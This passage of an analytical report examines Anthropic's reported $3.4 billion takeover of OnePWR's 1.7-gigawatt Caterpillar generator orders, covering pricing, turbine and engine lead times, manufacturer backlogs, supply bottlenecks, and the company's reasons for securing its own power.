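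In 2020, the US Energy Information Administration published cost estimates for finished power plants, prepared by the engineering firm Sargent & Lundy. In 2019 dollars, a 21-megawatt plant with four piston engines would cost $1,810 per kilowatt, and a 105-megawatt plant with two small turbines would cost $1,175. General inflation since then would raise these figures to roughly $2,300 and $1,500.

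Large turbine plants are a less useful comparison, though people quote their costs more often. In early 2025 John Ketchum, chief executive of the power company NextEra Energy, put the cost of a new combined-cycle plant at about $2,400 per kilowatt. A combined-cycle plant uses its turbines' exhaust heat to make more electricity, so it burns much less fuel than the machines Anthropic is likely to get, but it takes years to build.

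| Price | What it covers | Dollars per kilowatt |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's deal, 2026 | Generators, some or all of the installation, any payment to OnePWR | About 2,000 |
| Unused 2 MW engine sets made in 2020 | Generators in containers | 705 |
| Engine plant, 21 MW, US government estimate | Finished plant | 1,810 (about 2,300 after inflation) |
| Small-turbine plant, 105 MW, US government estimate | Finished plant | 1,175 (about 1,500 after inflation) |
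| Combined-cycle plant, NextEra, 2025 | Finished plant | About 2,400 |

If Anthropic's price includes installation, the two government estimates are the closest match, but both describe plants far smaller than 1.7 gigawatts. A buyer of several hundred identical engines should get a discount and spread its design costs over more engines. On the other hand, the price of power equipment has probably risen faster than prices in general.

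### How prices have changed since 2024

Prices for this kind of equipment have gone up since OnePWR placed its orders, but the size of the increase is unclear. ServerNews mentions a recent increase but gives no figure. Anthropic's registration statement, as Hong summarizes it, warns that makers of turbines, generators and other electrical equipment face higher prices, tariffs and limited production capacity. Companies have a legal incentive to list every risk they can think of in such a document, so the warning confirms little beyond the direction of prices.

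Caterpillar's retail sales of power generation equipment, which grew 72 percent in a year according to Owens, point the same way. But Caterpillar has been shipping more machines, which raises sales even if prices stay the same. Strong demand makes it easier to raise prices, but it doesn't show that Caterpillar raised them by any particular amount.

The clearest numbers are for large turbine plants. Ketchum compared the $2,400 per kilowatt of early 2025 with $785 for a plant that NextEra had finished in 2022. Most of the time between those two figures passed before OnePWR ordered, and both include labor and construction as well as turbines. They don't establish that the price of a Caterpillar engine tripled too. Several companies can supply engines of a few megawatts, whereas only three manufacturers make most of the world's largest turbines.

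Even a modest rise in generator prices would add a lot of value to an order this large. If a generator cost $800 per kilowatt in 2024 and $960 in late 2026, a rise of 20 percent, OnePWR's orders would have gained about $270 million in value. This assumes that Caterpillar had fixed the price. Manufacturers often include a clause in long-term orders that raises the price if metals or labor become more expensive, in which case Caterpillar would have received part of the gain.

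### How much extra Anthropic may have paid

The premium is whatever Anthropic paid above the normal cost of the same equipment and work. Based on the available figures, it could be anywhere from zero to about $1 billion.

The low end assumes that the machines are piston engines and that the price covers complete installation. The government's estimate of the normal cost of a small plant, adjusted for inflation, is about $2,300 per kilowatt, so Anthropic would have paid a little less than that. Economies of scale, OnePWR's older prices and its need for money could each explain the difference.

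At the high end, if the machines are small turbines, the adjusted estimate is about $1,500 per kilowatt, which leaves $500 per kilowatt, or $850 million, unexplained. The dealer's listing gives a similar result for engines. If generators make up half the cost of a finished plant, a generator set priced at $705 per kilowatt implies a plant at about $1,410 per kilowatt, and Anthropic would have paid roughly $1 billion more than that for 1.7 gigawatts.

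A premium as large as $2.2 billion is unlikely. It would require the $3.4 billion to have bought almost nothing except generators, and new generators to cost no more than the dealer's old stock. Every detailed account includes at least some engineering and construction, and nobody could buy 1.7 gigawatts of new Caterpillar equipment at the price of six-year-old sets.

To narrow the range, an outsider would need to know the generator model, the price in OnePWR's original contracts, and how the $3.4 billion is split among OnePWR, Caterpillar and the builders. None of this is public. The evidence is consistent with a premium of a few hundred million dollars or with no premium.

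A high premium might still have been worth paying. The price of $2,000 per kilowatt comes to about 3.3 cents per kilowatt-hour, before fuel and maintenance, if it is spread over 15 years at an 8 percent cost of capital and the plants run at 80 percent of capacity. A premium of $1 billion would be about one cent of that.

### When the machines should arrive

According to 凤凰网 and other press accounts, Anthropic should receive the generators in stages between late 2026 and late 2028. None of these accounts gives a detailed schedule or the number of machines due each year. If the deal included the 400 megawatts that OnePWR had in stock in February, almost a quarter of the capacity existed before Anthropic signed.

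If none of the 1.7 gigawatts had arrived by November 2026, Caterpillar would have to deliver an average of about 71 megawatts a month to finish in two years. That would be 28 G3520K engines a month, or about two Titan 350 turbines. Deliveries are likely to be less even, because manufacturers usually ship in batches and a buyer may ask for a delay when a site isn't ready.

Generators also take time to start producing electricity after they are delivered. At the Monarch Compute Campus, the AIP project that will use Caterpillar engines, the developers expect the generators and batteries to be ready within a few months of delivery, according to Cleveland Brothers (2026), a Caterpillar dealer. That forecast is for a site designed around the equipment. At the same pace, Anthropic's last generators would begin supplying power in early 2029.

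## How long buyers wait for gas generators and turbines

OnePWR placed its orders in about the autumn of 2024, and the last generators should reach Anthropic in late 2028, a wait of up to four years. According to a Tom's Hardware headline, Anthropic skipped a "six-year waitlist" by taking over the orders. Six years is a credible estimate for gas turbines in the United States, and it fits the very largest ones best. Caterpillar's piston engines arrive much sooner, and its turbines probably somewhat sooner.

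### Where the six-year figure comes from

The six-year figure almost certainly came from the energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie. The firm's *Gas turbine prices soar 195% as market faces supply-demand crisis*, an April 2026 announcement of a report on the US turbine market, refers to "six-year lead times". Reuters published the same estimate on November 9, the day of the Tom's Hardware article, in a story about data center developers looking for used turbines. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of that story, *AI Data Centers Are Buying Used Gas Turbines and Jet-Derived Units* (2026), Wood Mackenzie's Aurora Tenorio put the average US wait for a new turbine at about six years.

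The main example in Wood Mackenzie's announcement is a 9.2-gigawatt gas project that could need 24 to 30 heavy-duty turbines, or more than 300 megawatts each. Caterpillar's largest turbine produces about 38 megawatts, and the announcement doesn't mention piston engines. The headline therefore describes the order with a figure that is almost certainly for a different kind of machine.

Six years is at the high end even for large turbines. Tenorio told Reuters that delivery talks were "firmly focused on the 2030 to 2031 window", which is four to five years away. Bobby Noble, who manages gas turbine research at the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), puts the wait at more than five years for a large turbine and 18 to 36 months for a small one. However, Robb (2026) reports in *AI Data Centers Turn to Industrial Boilers and Steam Turbines for Power* that new turbine orders face delivery in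 2032, six years after the article appeared.

These estimates probably differ partly because people measure the wait differently. Some may count until the turbine leaves the factory, and others until the finished plant starts up, which can be a year or more later. Wood Mackenzie also said in its announcement that order books were sold through 2027, which is hard to reconcile with a six-year wait unless the six years include more than manufacturing. Four to six years is a reasonable range for a large turbine ordered in late 2026.

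### Caterpillar's own queue

Caterpillar discussed its order book on an earnings call on October 29, 2026. Its orders for piston engines now extend into 2029, and those for certain large turbines to 2030, according to *AI Infrastructure Boom Pushes Caterpillar (NYSE: CAT) Order Book To Record Levels* (Prior, 2026). "Large" must mean large by Caterpillar's standards.

These are the latest delivery dates in the order book, and a new customer would not necessarily have to wait that long. A developer whose building will be ready in 2029 doesn't need engines in 2027 and will ask for a later date. Some popular models may be sold out for years while others are available sooner. The latest dates seem not to have changed for a few months, because Morningstar's *Caterpillar Earnings*, a note on the previous quarter's results, already reported that the company was taking orders into 2029 and 2030.

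Caterpillar's backlog was $78 billion at the end of September 2026, up 96 percent in a year. In the autumn of 2025 it had reached a record $39.8 billion after rising $2.4 billion in one quarter, according to Construction Dive. Over the following year it grew by an average of more than $9 billion a quarter. The total includes construction and mining machines as well as power equipment.

Sales have grown much more slowly than the backlog. Caterpillar's Power & Energy division had sales of $8.8 billion in the third quarter, 18 percent more than a year before. Power generation, the part of the division that includes data center equipment, grew by 30 percent, according to ServerNews' *Caterpillar нарастит производство поршневых двигателей и турбин в ответ на спрос* (2026), which relays a report by Data Center Dynamics.

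If the whole $78 billion backlog were for Power & Energy, it would equal a little over two years of the division's sales at the current rate. The real share is smaller, which would shorten the wait. But the division's sales include a lot of spare parts and service work that isn't in the backlog, so the wait for a large engine could be longer than the average. Two to three years is a plausible guess for a large engine ordered now.

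Solar Turbines' machines may take longer. Dan Poole of ReflowX told Reuters that two used 14.5-megawatt Solar units had recently been sold, and that new ones would take five years to deliver. Noble's estimate for small turbines was 18 to 36 months. Poole was explaining why someone would buy a used machine, so his estimate may be too long. But Noble's dates from the spring, and the wait has probably lengthened since then because buyers have been moving to turbines of this size. By Noble's count, 70 percent of the turbines sold worldwide in 2025 were under 100 megawatts, and growth was especially strong between 3 and 20 megawatts.

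Caterpillar's executives named factory capacity as the main limit on the division's growth. The company is expanding production of both engines and turbines (Owens, 2026, *Caterpillar expands production of engines and turbines to meet data center demand*; ServerNews). Besides bringing back its 10-megawatt engine, it has converted a closed marine engine plant, which is quicker than building a new plant. The extra output will mostly help customers who order from now on.

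### American Intelligence and Power's 2-gigawatt order

One large Caterpillar order appears to have a much shorter wait than any of these estimates. In January 2026 American Intelligence and Power (AIP), the developer of the Monarch Compute Campus, announced that it had ordered 2 gigawatts of Caterpillar generators. Deliveries were reported for 2026 and 2027, which would put the last within two years of the announcement. If AIP is buying G3516 engines of 1.5 megawatts, Caterpillar has to supply more than 1,300 of them by the end of 2027.

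An earlier reservation could explain the speed. Companies negotiate orders of this size for months before announcing them, and AIP or a Caterpillar dealer may have held production slots during the talks, though there is no public evidence of this.

A buyer may not have needed a reservation to get these dates. In the autumn of 2025, Caterpillar's backlog was about half its present size, or a little over a year of Power & Energy sales by the same rough estimate. A customer that joined the queue that winter could reasonably expect engines in 2027. The type of engine matters too, because the G3516 belongs to a family that Caterpillar also sells for ships, oil fields and backup power. Its factories already make these engines in quantity and can shift some production from one use to another.

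A reservation therefore seems likely for the generators due in 2026 and unnecessary for those due in 2027. These dates are only planned, and a manufacturer that takes on more than 1,300 engines for one customer while its other orders double could easily fall behind.

The AIP order is the best evidence that the six-year figure doesn't apply to Caterpillar engines. It is weaker evidence of how long a buyer would wait today, because many other customers have joined the queue since January.

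### How much time Anthropic saved

If OnePWR had ordered engines, taking over its orders probably saved Anthropic one to two years. A new order for 1.7 gigawatts placed in September 2026 might have arrived between 2028 and 2030, instead of between late 2026 and late 2028.

The gain would be larger for turbines. Poole estimates that a new order for Solar's turbines would arrive in late 2031, which is three years after the last of Anthropic's generators and about five years after the first. Only the five-year gap comes close to the headline, and it holds only if the deal is for turbines, Poole's broker-style estimate is right and the first deliveries arrive on time.

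Saving even one year could matter a lot to a company short of computing power. But Anthropic had options other than taking over OnePWR's orders or waiting six years.

### GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi

Most of the world's large turbines come from GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries. Anthropic isn't buying from them, but customers who can't get a large turbine often order several smaller ones, or engines, instead.

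GE Vernova signed agreements for 21 gigawatts of gas turbines in the first quarter of 2026, which brought its total of firm orders and slot reservations to 100 gigawatts. It then expected to reach at least 110 gigawatts by the end of the year, according to Industrial Info Resources. By July the total had reached 116 gigawatts, according to *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW* (Martucci, 2026).

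Siemens Energy had firm turbine orders of about 60 gigawatts at the end of March, according to S&P Global, and expected orders and reservations together to reach 90 to 100 gigawatts by the end of its financial year in September. It booked another 15 gigawatts in the following quarter, according to *Siemens’ gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing* (Penrod, 2026). Its order book grew by only about 10 gigawatts, which implies that it delivered roughly 5 gigawatts in those three months. At that pace it would take about three and a half years to deliver the remaining orders, which matches the lead time it gives customers.

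Mitsubishi's backlog is smaller but growing quickly. According to EUCI, it was 32 gigawatts in August, up from 23 gigawatts in 2025. Mitsubishi received ten orders for large turbines in a single quarter, six from Japan and four from the United States. In late October, Bloomberg reported that demand was pushing Mitsubishi Power's deliveries out to 2031. *Центри обробки даних в США задіяли для генерації електроживлення старі реактивні двигуни* (Сизов, 2026) repeats that date.

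| Manufacturer | Turbine backlog | Delivery for new customers | Expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GE Vernova | 116 GW, including reservations (July 2026) | 2031 | From about 50 large turbines a year to 70–80 by late 2026 |
| Siemens Energy | Nearly 70 GW of firm orders (August 2026) | Three years or more | Key factories running around the clock, $1 billion of US investment |
| Mitsubishi | 32 GW of orders (August 2026) | 2031 | Twice the 2024 capacity, through 2028 |

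The backlogs add up to about 218 gigawatts. Wood Mackenzie estimates that the world's turbine factories can produce 60 to 70 gigawatts a year, so these three companies' backlogs equal three to four years of global output. Their customers will wait somewhat longer, because other manufacturers account for part of that capacity. The total includes reservations as well as firm orders, but it suggests deliveries around 2030 or 2031, so an average wait of six years seems a little long.

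Wood Mackenzie's more widely quoted comparison is between 110 gigawatts of orders and the same 60 to 70 gigawatts of capacity. The 110 gigawatts is probably one year's orders, since Noble counts 100.3 gigawatts of turbines ordered in 2025 and 58.2 gigawatts in 2024. Press reports sometimes present the 110 gigawatts as the whole queue.

### Other engine makers and ways around the queue

Anders Lindberg, who heads Wärtsilä's energy business, told Reuters that the company has booked about 3 gigawatts of US data center orders for its gas engines. If that total includes the 790-megawatt Texas plant, the plant makes up about a quarter of it. At nearly 19 megawatts per engine, 3 gigawatts is about 160 engines. Jenbacher in Austria and Bergen Engines in Norway also make large gas engines, but comparable backlog figures for them are hard to find.

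The wait has also brought less familiar turbine suppliers into the US market. The Italian manufacturer Ansaldo Energia is returning to it (Patel, 2026, *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market*). South Korea's Doosan Enerbility has overtaken Siemens Energy in number of US turbine orders, according to ServerNews.

Some developers avoid new turbines. In April 2026 Crusoe ordered 13 generator sets from ProEnergy, which builds power equipment around overhauled aircraft engine cores. The sets total 650 megawatts, and ProEnergy plans to deliver them by summer 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Data Center Developers Seek Used Turbines as Orders Outstrip Capacity* (2026). That is a wait of about 15 months. Elon Musk's xAI has installed eight converted jet engines in Mississippi to power its Colossus 2 data center. Audun Martinsen, an analyst at Rystad Energy, told *The New York Times* that this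 equipment can get a data center running within 24 months.

Robb describes another option, in which a data center burns gas in a factory-built industrial boiler and uses the steam to drive a turbine. Steam turbines don't need the heat-resistant blades that are delaying gas turbine production. A simple boiler plant usually burns more fuel for the same electricity, so a developer that chooses one spends more on fuel in order to start sooner.

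These alternatives limit how much an early place in Caterpillar's schedule is worth, but there are only so many old engine cores to rebuild. Ana Amicarella, chief executive of the turbine service company EthosEnergy, called the market for used machines "very, very hot right now".

### What limits production

The worst bottleneck for gas turbines is the hot section, the part just behind the burners. The gas there is hot enough to melt the blades, so cooling air flows through channels inside each blade and a ceramic coating shields the outside. Foundries cast the blades that face the harshest conditions as a single crystal of nickel alloy, because hot metal under load tends to stretch and crack along the boundaries between crystals. The casting has to solidify slowly from one end to the other, and a small flaw can ruin it.

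Only a handful of companies can make single-crystal blades in large numbers, according to Wood Mackenzie. Noble warns that if turbine makers bring in inexperienced suppliers too quickly, the parts could have quality problems and shorter lives, which an owner might discover only after years of operation.

The biggest turbines also need large forgings, which are heavy steel parts shaped in a press under great force, and very few places in the world can make them at that size. Noble told Utility Dive that this is one reason smaller turbines arrive sooner. Buyers have ordered more of the smaller turbines as a result, so a shortage that began with the largest machines has spread to companies such as Solar.

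Piston engines need an iron block and a steel crankshaft. In an engine of several megawatts, both are big castings or forgings that require special machine tools to finish, and fewer suppliers can make them as they get larger. Engines for data centers also compete for these parts with ships, gas pipelines and the diesel generators that data centers keep for emergencies. Even so, engine makers can probably expand faster than makers of large turbines, because the parts are smaller, more companies know how to make them, and a closed engine plant can be reopened, as Caterpillar has shown. U.S. engine manufacturers are also building new production space because of data center demand, according to Industrial Info Resources' *Data Centers Prompt U.S. Engine Manufacturing Buildout*.

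Skilled workers are scarce at every stage, from the machinists, welders and inspectors in the factory to the engineers and construction crews the power plant needs once the equipment arrives. Tariffs add to the strain, and Caterpillar expects them to cost it about $2.2 billion in 2026, before anything it recovers through higher prices. In the spring, Noble was also worried that restricted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz would affect the price and availability of turbine components.

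Manufacturers could expand more than they have, but they hesitate because a new factory takes years to build and needs decades of steady orders. The older companies are also wary because turbine orders collapsed after 2000 and left them with far too much capacity. Mitsubishi's chief financial officer, Hiroshi Nishio, cautioned that doubling capacity did not mean the company was "immediately seeking to book twice as many orders as before".

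GE Vernova's spending suggests similar caution. Raising its output of large turbines by 40 to 60 percent will cost a little over $160 million, according to Wood Mackenzie. That is a small sum for a company with a total order book of $197 billion, by ServerNews' count, and it appears to be for getting more out of existing plants. Manufacturers also profit from the shortage. GE Vernova's chief executive, Scott Strazik, spoke in April of "favorable pricing trends", and a manufacturer that built enough factories to eliminate the queue would have to accept lower prices.

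Noble thinks the comparison with the earlier boom is limited, because demand then was concentrated in one sector, whereas today's orders also come from industry, electrification and utilities that need to replace old plants. This is a good reason to think orders won't fall to nothing, but it is less reassuring for a company such as Caterpillar, whose recent growth in power generation depends heavily on data centers.

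### How much of the backlog is real demand

A backlog can be larger than the amount of equipment customers will eventually install, for several reasons.

Some orders are duplicates. Suppose a developer needs 500 megawatts and doesn't know which manufacturer can deliver first. It might reserve 500 megawatts with each of three companies and cancel two reservations later. Until then, the industry's books show 1,500 megawatts of demand for a 500-megawatt plant. Duplication can also happen when a data center company asks three utilities for power and then picks one, because all three may have reserved turbines to serve it.

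Other buyers order turbines before they have a customer for the power. *The Four-Year Wait for a Transformer* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that Chevron ordered seven GE Vernova turbines about two years before it signed the agreement with Microsoft that the turbines will serve. Chevron could afford to wait for a customer, but OnePWR could not pay for its generators alone.

Caterpillar presumably counted OnePWR's 1.7 gigawatts of orders in its backlog for about two years. The backlog total would not have distinguished them from orders by a utility with a strong balance sheet.

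It is hard to tell how common any of this is. EPRI declines to estimate the US supply gap because the purpose of individual orders is often unclear, and Noble notes that some buyers are ordering turbines only for contingency planning. The available totals give some reason for suspicion. US buyers ordered 43.1 gigawatts of turbines in 2025. Wood Mackenzie expects developers to secure equipment for only 63 gigawatts of new gas capacity from 2026 through 2030, apparently also in the United States, and expects orders to peak in 2026. Another year or two of orders at the 2025 rate would exceed what it expects developers to build by 2030. The surplus could be for plants that will open after 2030 or not at all.

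Morningstar attributes a recent fall in Caterpillar's shares to a prominent short seller, an investor who profits if the price drops. Morningstar still raised its own valuation of the company, but concedes that it is assuming "tremendous growth".

The manufacturers reply that their customers are serious. A Siemens Energy executive said the company saw no slowdown and called the market "supply-constrained rather than demand-constrained". The company aims to turn reservations into firm orders within six to 12 months on average, which would limit how long customers could hold a slot without committing. Strazik stresses that GE Vernova's customers are increasingly diverse. Caterpillar's chief executive, Joseph Creed, has said that the largest data center customers regularly discuss their long-term plans with the company, and said in August that "no one is slowing down at the moment."

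These answers are most convincing about casual reservations, since a customer that has signed a firm order and paid a large deposit is unlikely to hold a duplicate for long. They are less convincing about data center demand itself, because the customers Creed talks to all rely on the same AI forecasts. If those forecasts are too high, the backlog will be too large even if every customer intends to use what it ordered.

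The manufacturers could also point out that OnePWR's order was weak by normal credit standards, yet the generators went to another buyer instead of back to the factory. As long as equipment is scarce, Caterpillar loses little when one developer runs out of money, because someone else will want the machines. In a downturn, that protection would disappear and waiting times would fall quickly. A new buyer might then get generators from a canceled order before Anthropic gets the last of its own.

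## Why Anthropic took on generators of its own

Anthropic has not explained why it took over OnePWR's orders, but it has described its need for data centers and electricity at length. The main source is its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on October 26, before selling shares to the public, and followed with amendments in November. Anthropic says it doesn't have enough computing power and may have to wait years for electrical equipment. It also rents nearly everything it uses, so buying generators is unusual for it.

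### The shortage of computing power

Anthropic told investors that customers want more computing power (compute) than it has, and that it has underestimated its needs before, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026). The shortage is expensive. Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term compute in the third quarter of 2026, according to Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026). It had an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $17.0 billion, after a profit of $974 million the quarter before. That quarter's short-term compute cost more than all of the generators, although the $5 billion also paid for the use of chips.

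Large new data centers were not opening fast enough. Anthropic and OpenAI were looking for sites of 20 to 30 megawatts to use in the meantime, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic scramble for smaller data centers* (Uko, 2026). If OnePWR's orders were for piston engines, they could also supply sites of this size. About ten of the larger Caterpillar engines, plus spares, would supply 25 megawatts.

Anthropic also depends on competitors. Its three main cloud suppliers, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, need compute for their own AI products, and Anthropic warned that they could "prioritize their own compute needs" (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). All three have invested in Anthropic and use its models, so they have reasons to keep supplying it. Still, Anthropic could use generators it controls at a site that none of them runs.

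### Anthropic Direct

Anthropic Direct is the company's program for getting dedicated data centers outside the big cloud services. Anthropic leases chips directly and puts them in buildings that other companies, including Fluidstack, develop and operate for it. The first of these data centers opened in 2026.

The program lets Anthropic commit to a building first and to the chips later. A data center takes a long time to build but makes up a fairly small part of the total cost, which is mostly chips. Anthropic therefore aims to "secure data center capacity early while deferring larger accelerator [AI chip] investments", according to the S-1, which Hong quotes. Anthropic obtains compute 12 to 18 months before it becomes available, so it can wait to see how much it needs and which of the four chip families it uses is best.

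The same reasoning applies to generators, which cost little compared with chips and take longer to arrive. The $3.4 billion for the generators is less than 3 percent of the $125.2 billion in rent that Anthropic owes over five years under its Anthropic Direct leases, according to Forlini's figures. If those chips couldn't run for lack of generators, Anthropic would waste far more on rent than the generators cost.

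The purchase departs from the program in one way, since Anthropic has done part of its partners' job of securing the land, buildings and power. The most likely explanation is that it did not expect them to find enough equipment in time. It warned in the S-1 that transformers, turbines, generators, substations and other electrical equipment can take years to obtain. According to EconoTimes, it said in the November 2 amendment that access to electricity limits data center expansion in several markets, including the United States. The generators relieve only one of these shortages, since a power plant also needs transformers and switchgear.

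### Commitments of $900.9 billion

Anthropic's purchase and lease commitments rose from $895.4 billion in the November 2 amendment to $900.9 billion in the November 10 amendment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Most of these commitments are for compute and supporting infrastructure.

| Commitments | November 2 | November 10 | Increase |
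|---|---|---|---|
| Due in the 12 months after September 30, 2026 | $69.8 billion | $70.7 billion | $0.9 billion |
| Expected before December 31, 2030, including the amount above | $447.5 billion | $451.6 billion | $4.1 billion |
| Total, through 2045 | $895.4 billion | $900.9 billion | $5.5 billion |

Of the November 2 total, $213.8 billion, or about a quarter, was subject to contractual conditions or termination rights, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026). Anthropic might therefore be able to avoid paying that part.

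OnePWR does not appear in the November 2 amendment. Hong, who covered both the deal and the November 10 version, reports no mention of it in that version either, so it is unclear whether the total includes the generator orders.

The generators probably don't explain the $5.5 billion increase, though it is large enough to include the $3.4 billion. Anthropic agreed to the deal in September, so if the orders belong in the total, they should already have been in the first version. The payment dates also match poorly, because only $0.9 billion of the increase is due by the end of September 2027, and Anthropic should have paid for a large share of the machines by then. Anthropic more likely signed or changed other contracts in early November.

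### A change from leasing

Anthropic had bought little physical equipment before this deal. It spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, a seventh of the price of the generators. Its future leases were far larger, at about $321.4 billion by the end of June, counting only those still to begin.

Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* describes several of Anthropic's rental deals. Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity through May 2029, though either company can cancel with 90 days' notice. It leased about 401 megawatts at a Kentucky campus from TeraWulf for 20 years. A separate company set up for the purpose bought Google's AI chips and leases them to Anthropic. It has about $35 billion of debt, and the chipmaker Broadcom guarantees $29 billion of that.

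Anthropic has arranged some of its power in a similar way. Global Data Center Hub found that certain contracts for dedicated power and data centers have initial terms of 20 years and payments that rise every year. Anthropic owes take-or-pay payments even if it doesn't use the capacity, and the supplier passes on fuel costs without a cap. Anthropic has also guaranteed up to $500 million of a data center provider's contract to buy power.

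Under these terms, Anthropic already bears some fuel costs and some of the risk of falling demand, so owning generators mainly adds the risks that they arrive late, break down or lose their resale value.

Anthropic may not own the generators for long. It could sell them to a developer or a finance company and pay rent to use them, much as it does with Google's chips. A data center developer that received generators this way could offer Anthropic an earlier opening date. No published account mentions such a plan, but it would fit Anthropic's usual practice of leaving the ownership of infrastructure to others. Anthropic could also decide to keep the generators, since it expects more of its infrastructure investment to take the form of capital spending and other commitments, including leases.

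### Five ways to get power

On-site power is now common in the AI industry. In *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?*, Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) of the research firm SemiAnalysis count 75 gigawatts of firm equipment orders for on-site power at AI data centers. About 20 gigawatts of that is from the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic's 1.7 gigawatts is a little over 2 percent of the total. In many of these projects, a company other than the AI developer owns the generators.

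The table shows the usual division of costs under each route, though individual contracts differ.

| Route | Who owns the machines | Who bears the cost of delay | Who bears the fuel cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid connection | Utilities and power companies | Mostly the data center's owner or tenant | Electricity customers, through their rates |
| Power purchase agreement | A power developer | The developer and the customer, depending on the penalties | Often the customer |
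| Turnkey supplier or lease | The supplier or landlord | Mostly the supplier, up to the contract's limits | Usually the customer |
| Buying a developer | The buyer | The buyer | The buyer, unless it sells the power to others |
| Taking over equipment orders | The buyer, after delivery | The buyer, less any compensation from the manufacturer | The buyer |

A grid connection requires the least work from an AI company, because utilities and power companies run the plants. The wait can be long, and Holbrook and colleagues note that grid contracts usually have fewer penalties for late delivery than contracts for on-site power. Anthropic also made this route more expensive for itself when it promised, in *Covering electricity price increases*, to pay for all the grid upgrades needed to connect its data centers and to work on bringing new generation online to match their demand. Google, Amazon,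 Meta, Microsoft, Oracle, OpenAI and xAI signed a nonbinding pledge at the White House in March to provide, build or buy power for their data centers, according to PV Tech's *Google finalises Intersect acquisition to bring data centre power in-house* (2026). Generators at the data center are one way to keep such promises.

A customer can buy electricity from the company that develops the power plant, as in Microsoft's current 2.7-gigawatt deal with Chevron. If a different company is building the data center, the customer has two independent contracts and may have to pay for a building without power, or for power it has nowhere to use. Some of the sites Oracle is developing for OpenAI have separate contracts like these.

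This route also depends on whether the developer can raise money. Lenders look for a long-term contract with a customer, but the customer wants a credible schedule before signing, and the developer can't offer that schedule until it has paid deposits on equipment. If Anthropic had bought electricity from OnePWR, as it first planned, it would have depended on a supplier that might never receive its machines. Anthropic could have guaranteed OnePWR's debts, as it did for the data center provider's power contract, but taking over the orders also let it decide where the generators would go.

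A turnkey supplier or landlord takes on more of the work. Microsoft has signed for well over 2 gigawatts of on-site power through leases with companies such as Crusoe, which builds data centers and their power plants together. These projects often cost their developers more than $20 million per megawatt, compared with about $5 million for the power plant alone. Other suppliers provide only the power. VoltaGrid, for example, guarantees capacity and reliability under long-term contracts.

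Anthropic and Meta have each signed deals for 300 to 500 megawatts with Enchanted Rock, a Houston supplier also known as ERock. Its generator sets produce only half a megawatt each, so Anthropic's 470 megawatts would require about 940. Energy Capital HTX described Anthropic's deal as an equipment order, but Enchanted Rock also sells power as a service, so Anthropic may not own the generators. Holbrook and colleagues also report that Anthropic's main Texas campus, which has financial backing from Google, will have more than 1.5 gigawatts of off-grid generation. They published this about two weeks before the reported date of the OnePWR deal, and it is unclear whether any of OnePWR's generators will go there.

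In March 2026, Google completed its $4.75 billion purchase of Intersect Power, which develops renewable energy projects. The previous owners moved Intersect's existing grid-connected business into a new company, IPX Power, so Google mainly acquired the ability to develop more projects alongside its data centers. Google paid $1.35 billion more than Anthropic did and got an organization that can keep building plants, while Anthropic got no staff but got generators sooner than a new order would have delivered them. Google is also using other routes, including 930 megawatts of off-grid gas turbines in Armstrong County, Texas, and 900 megawatts of fuel cells in Wyoming.

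xAI's approach is the closest to Anthropic's. It built its own power plant for the Colossus 2 data center because it thought this was the fastest way to add compute, and it is expanding the plant to 41 turbines with a capacity of 1.2 gigawatts. Holbrook and colleagues think xAI paid with money from shareholders, which would have spared it the wait for lenders. But xAI had a site and a data center to match its turbines, whereas nobody has reported where Anthropic's generators will go.

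### What a year's earlier start could be worth

Holbrook and colleagues estimate that a gigawatt of IT capacity, the power available to chips and other computing equipment, can bring in $100 billion a year from customers who pay to use AI models, with a gross margin of at least 90 percent. A power plant has to be larger because it also runs the cooling and needs spare generators. OpenAI's off-grid campus in Shackelford County, Texas, will have 1.4 gigawatts of IT capacity and more than 500 engines of 4.25 megawatts each, or at least 2.1 gigawatts of generators. At that ratio, Anthropic's 1.7 gigawatts of generators would support about 1.1 gigawatts of IT capacity. The example below uses 1 gigawatt.

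If taking over the orders let Anthropic start this gigawatt a year sooner, the company would gain $100 billion in revenue and keep about $90 billion after the cost of running the models. At that rate, it would earn back the $3.4 billion in two weeks. The gain would be the same if the generators arrived in stages, as long as each one started a year earlier than it otherwise would have.

The real gain would almost certainly be smaller. Reaching $100 billion would require all of the computing to serve paying customers at today's prices, but Anthropic also needs compute to train new models, which earns nothing right away. SemiAnalysis also has a commercial interest in the subject, since it sells data on the on-site power industry.

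A more cautious estimate can be made from the price of rented compute. 22V Research (2026) puts recent deals for Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips at about $16 million per megawatt a year, or $16 billion per gigawatt. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $11.6 billion and spent $5.6 billion on compute, or about $2.07 of revenue for each dollar spent on compute. At that ratio, a gigawatt rented for $16 billion a year would bring in about $33 billion, leaving about $17 billion after the cost of the compute.

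| One gigawatt, one year earlier | SemiAnalysis estimate | Cautious estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Extra revenue | $100 billion | $33 billion |
| Left after compute costs | $90 billion | $17 billion |
| Time to earn back $3.4 billion | 2 weeks | 10 weeks |
| Time to earn back a premium of $1 billion | 4 days | 3 weeks |

Even the cautious estimate could be too high, because it uses the average return on Anthropic's compute in a profitable quarter, and extra capacity may earn less than the average. Both estimates also hold only if electricity is the last thing missing. Having the generators early is worth nothing if the building or the chips are a year late.

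By the cautious estimate, even a $1 billion premium would be worth paying for a 6 percent chance of starting a gigawatt of capacity one year sooner, so Anthropic did not need to be confident of gaining a full year.

### The case for not owning

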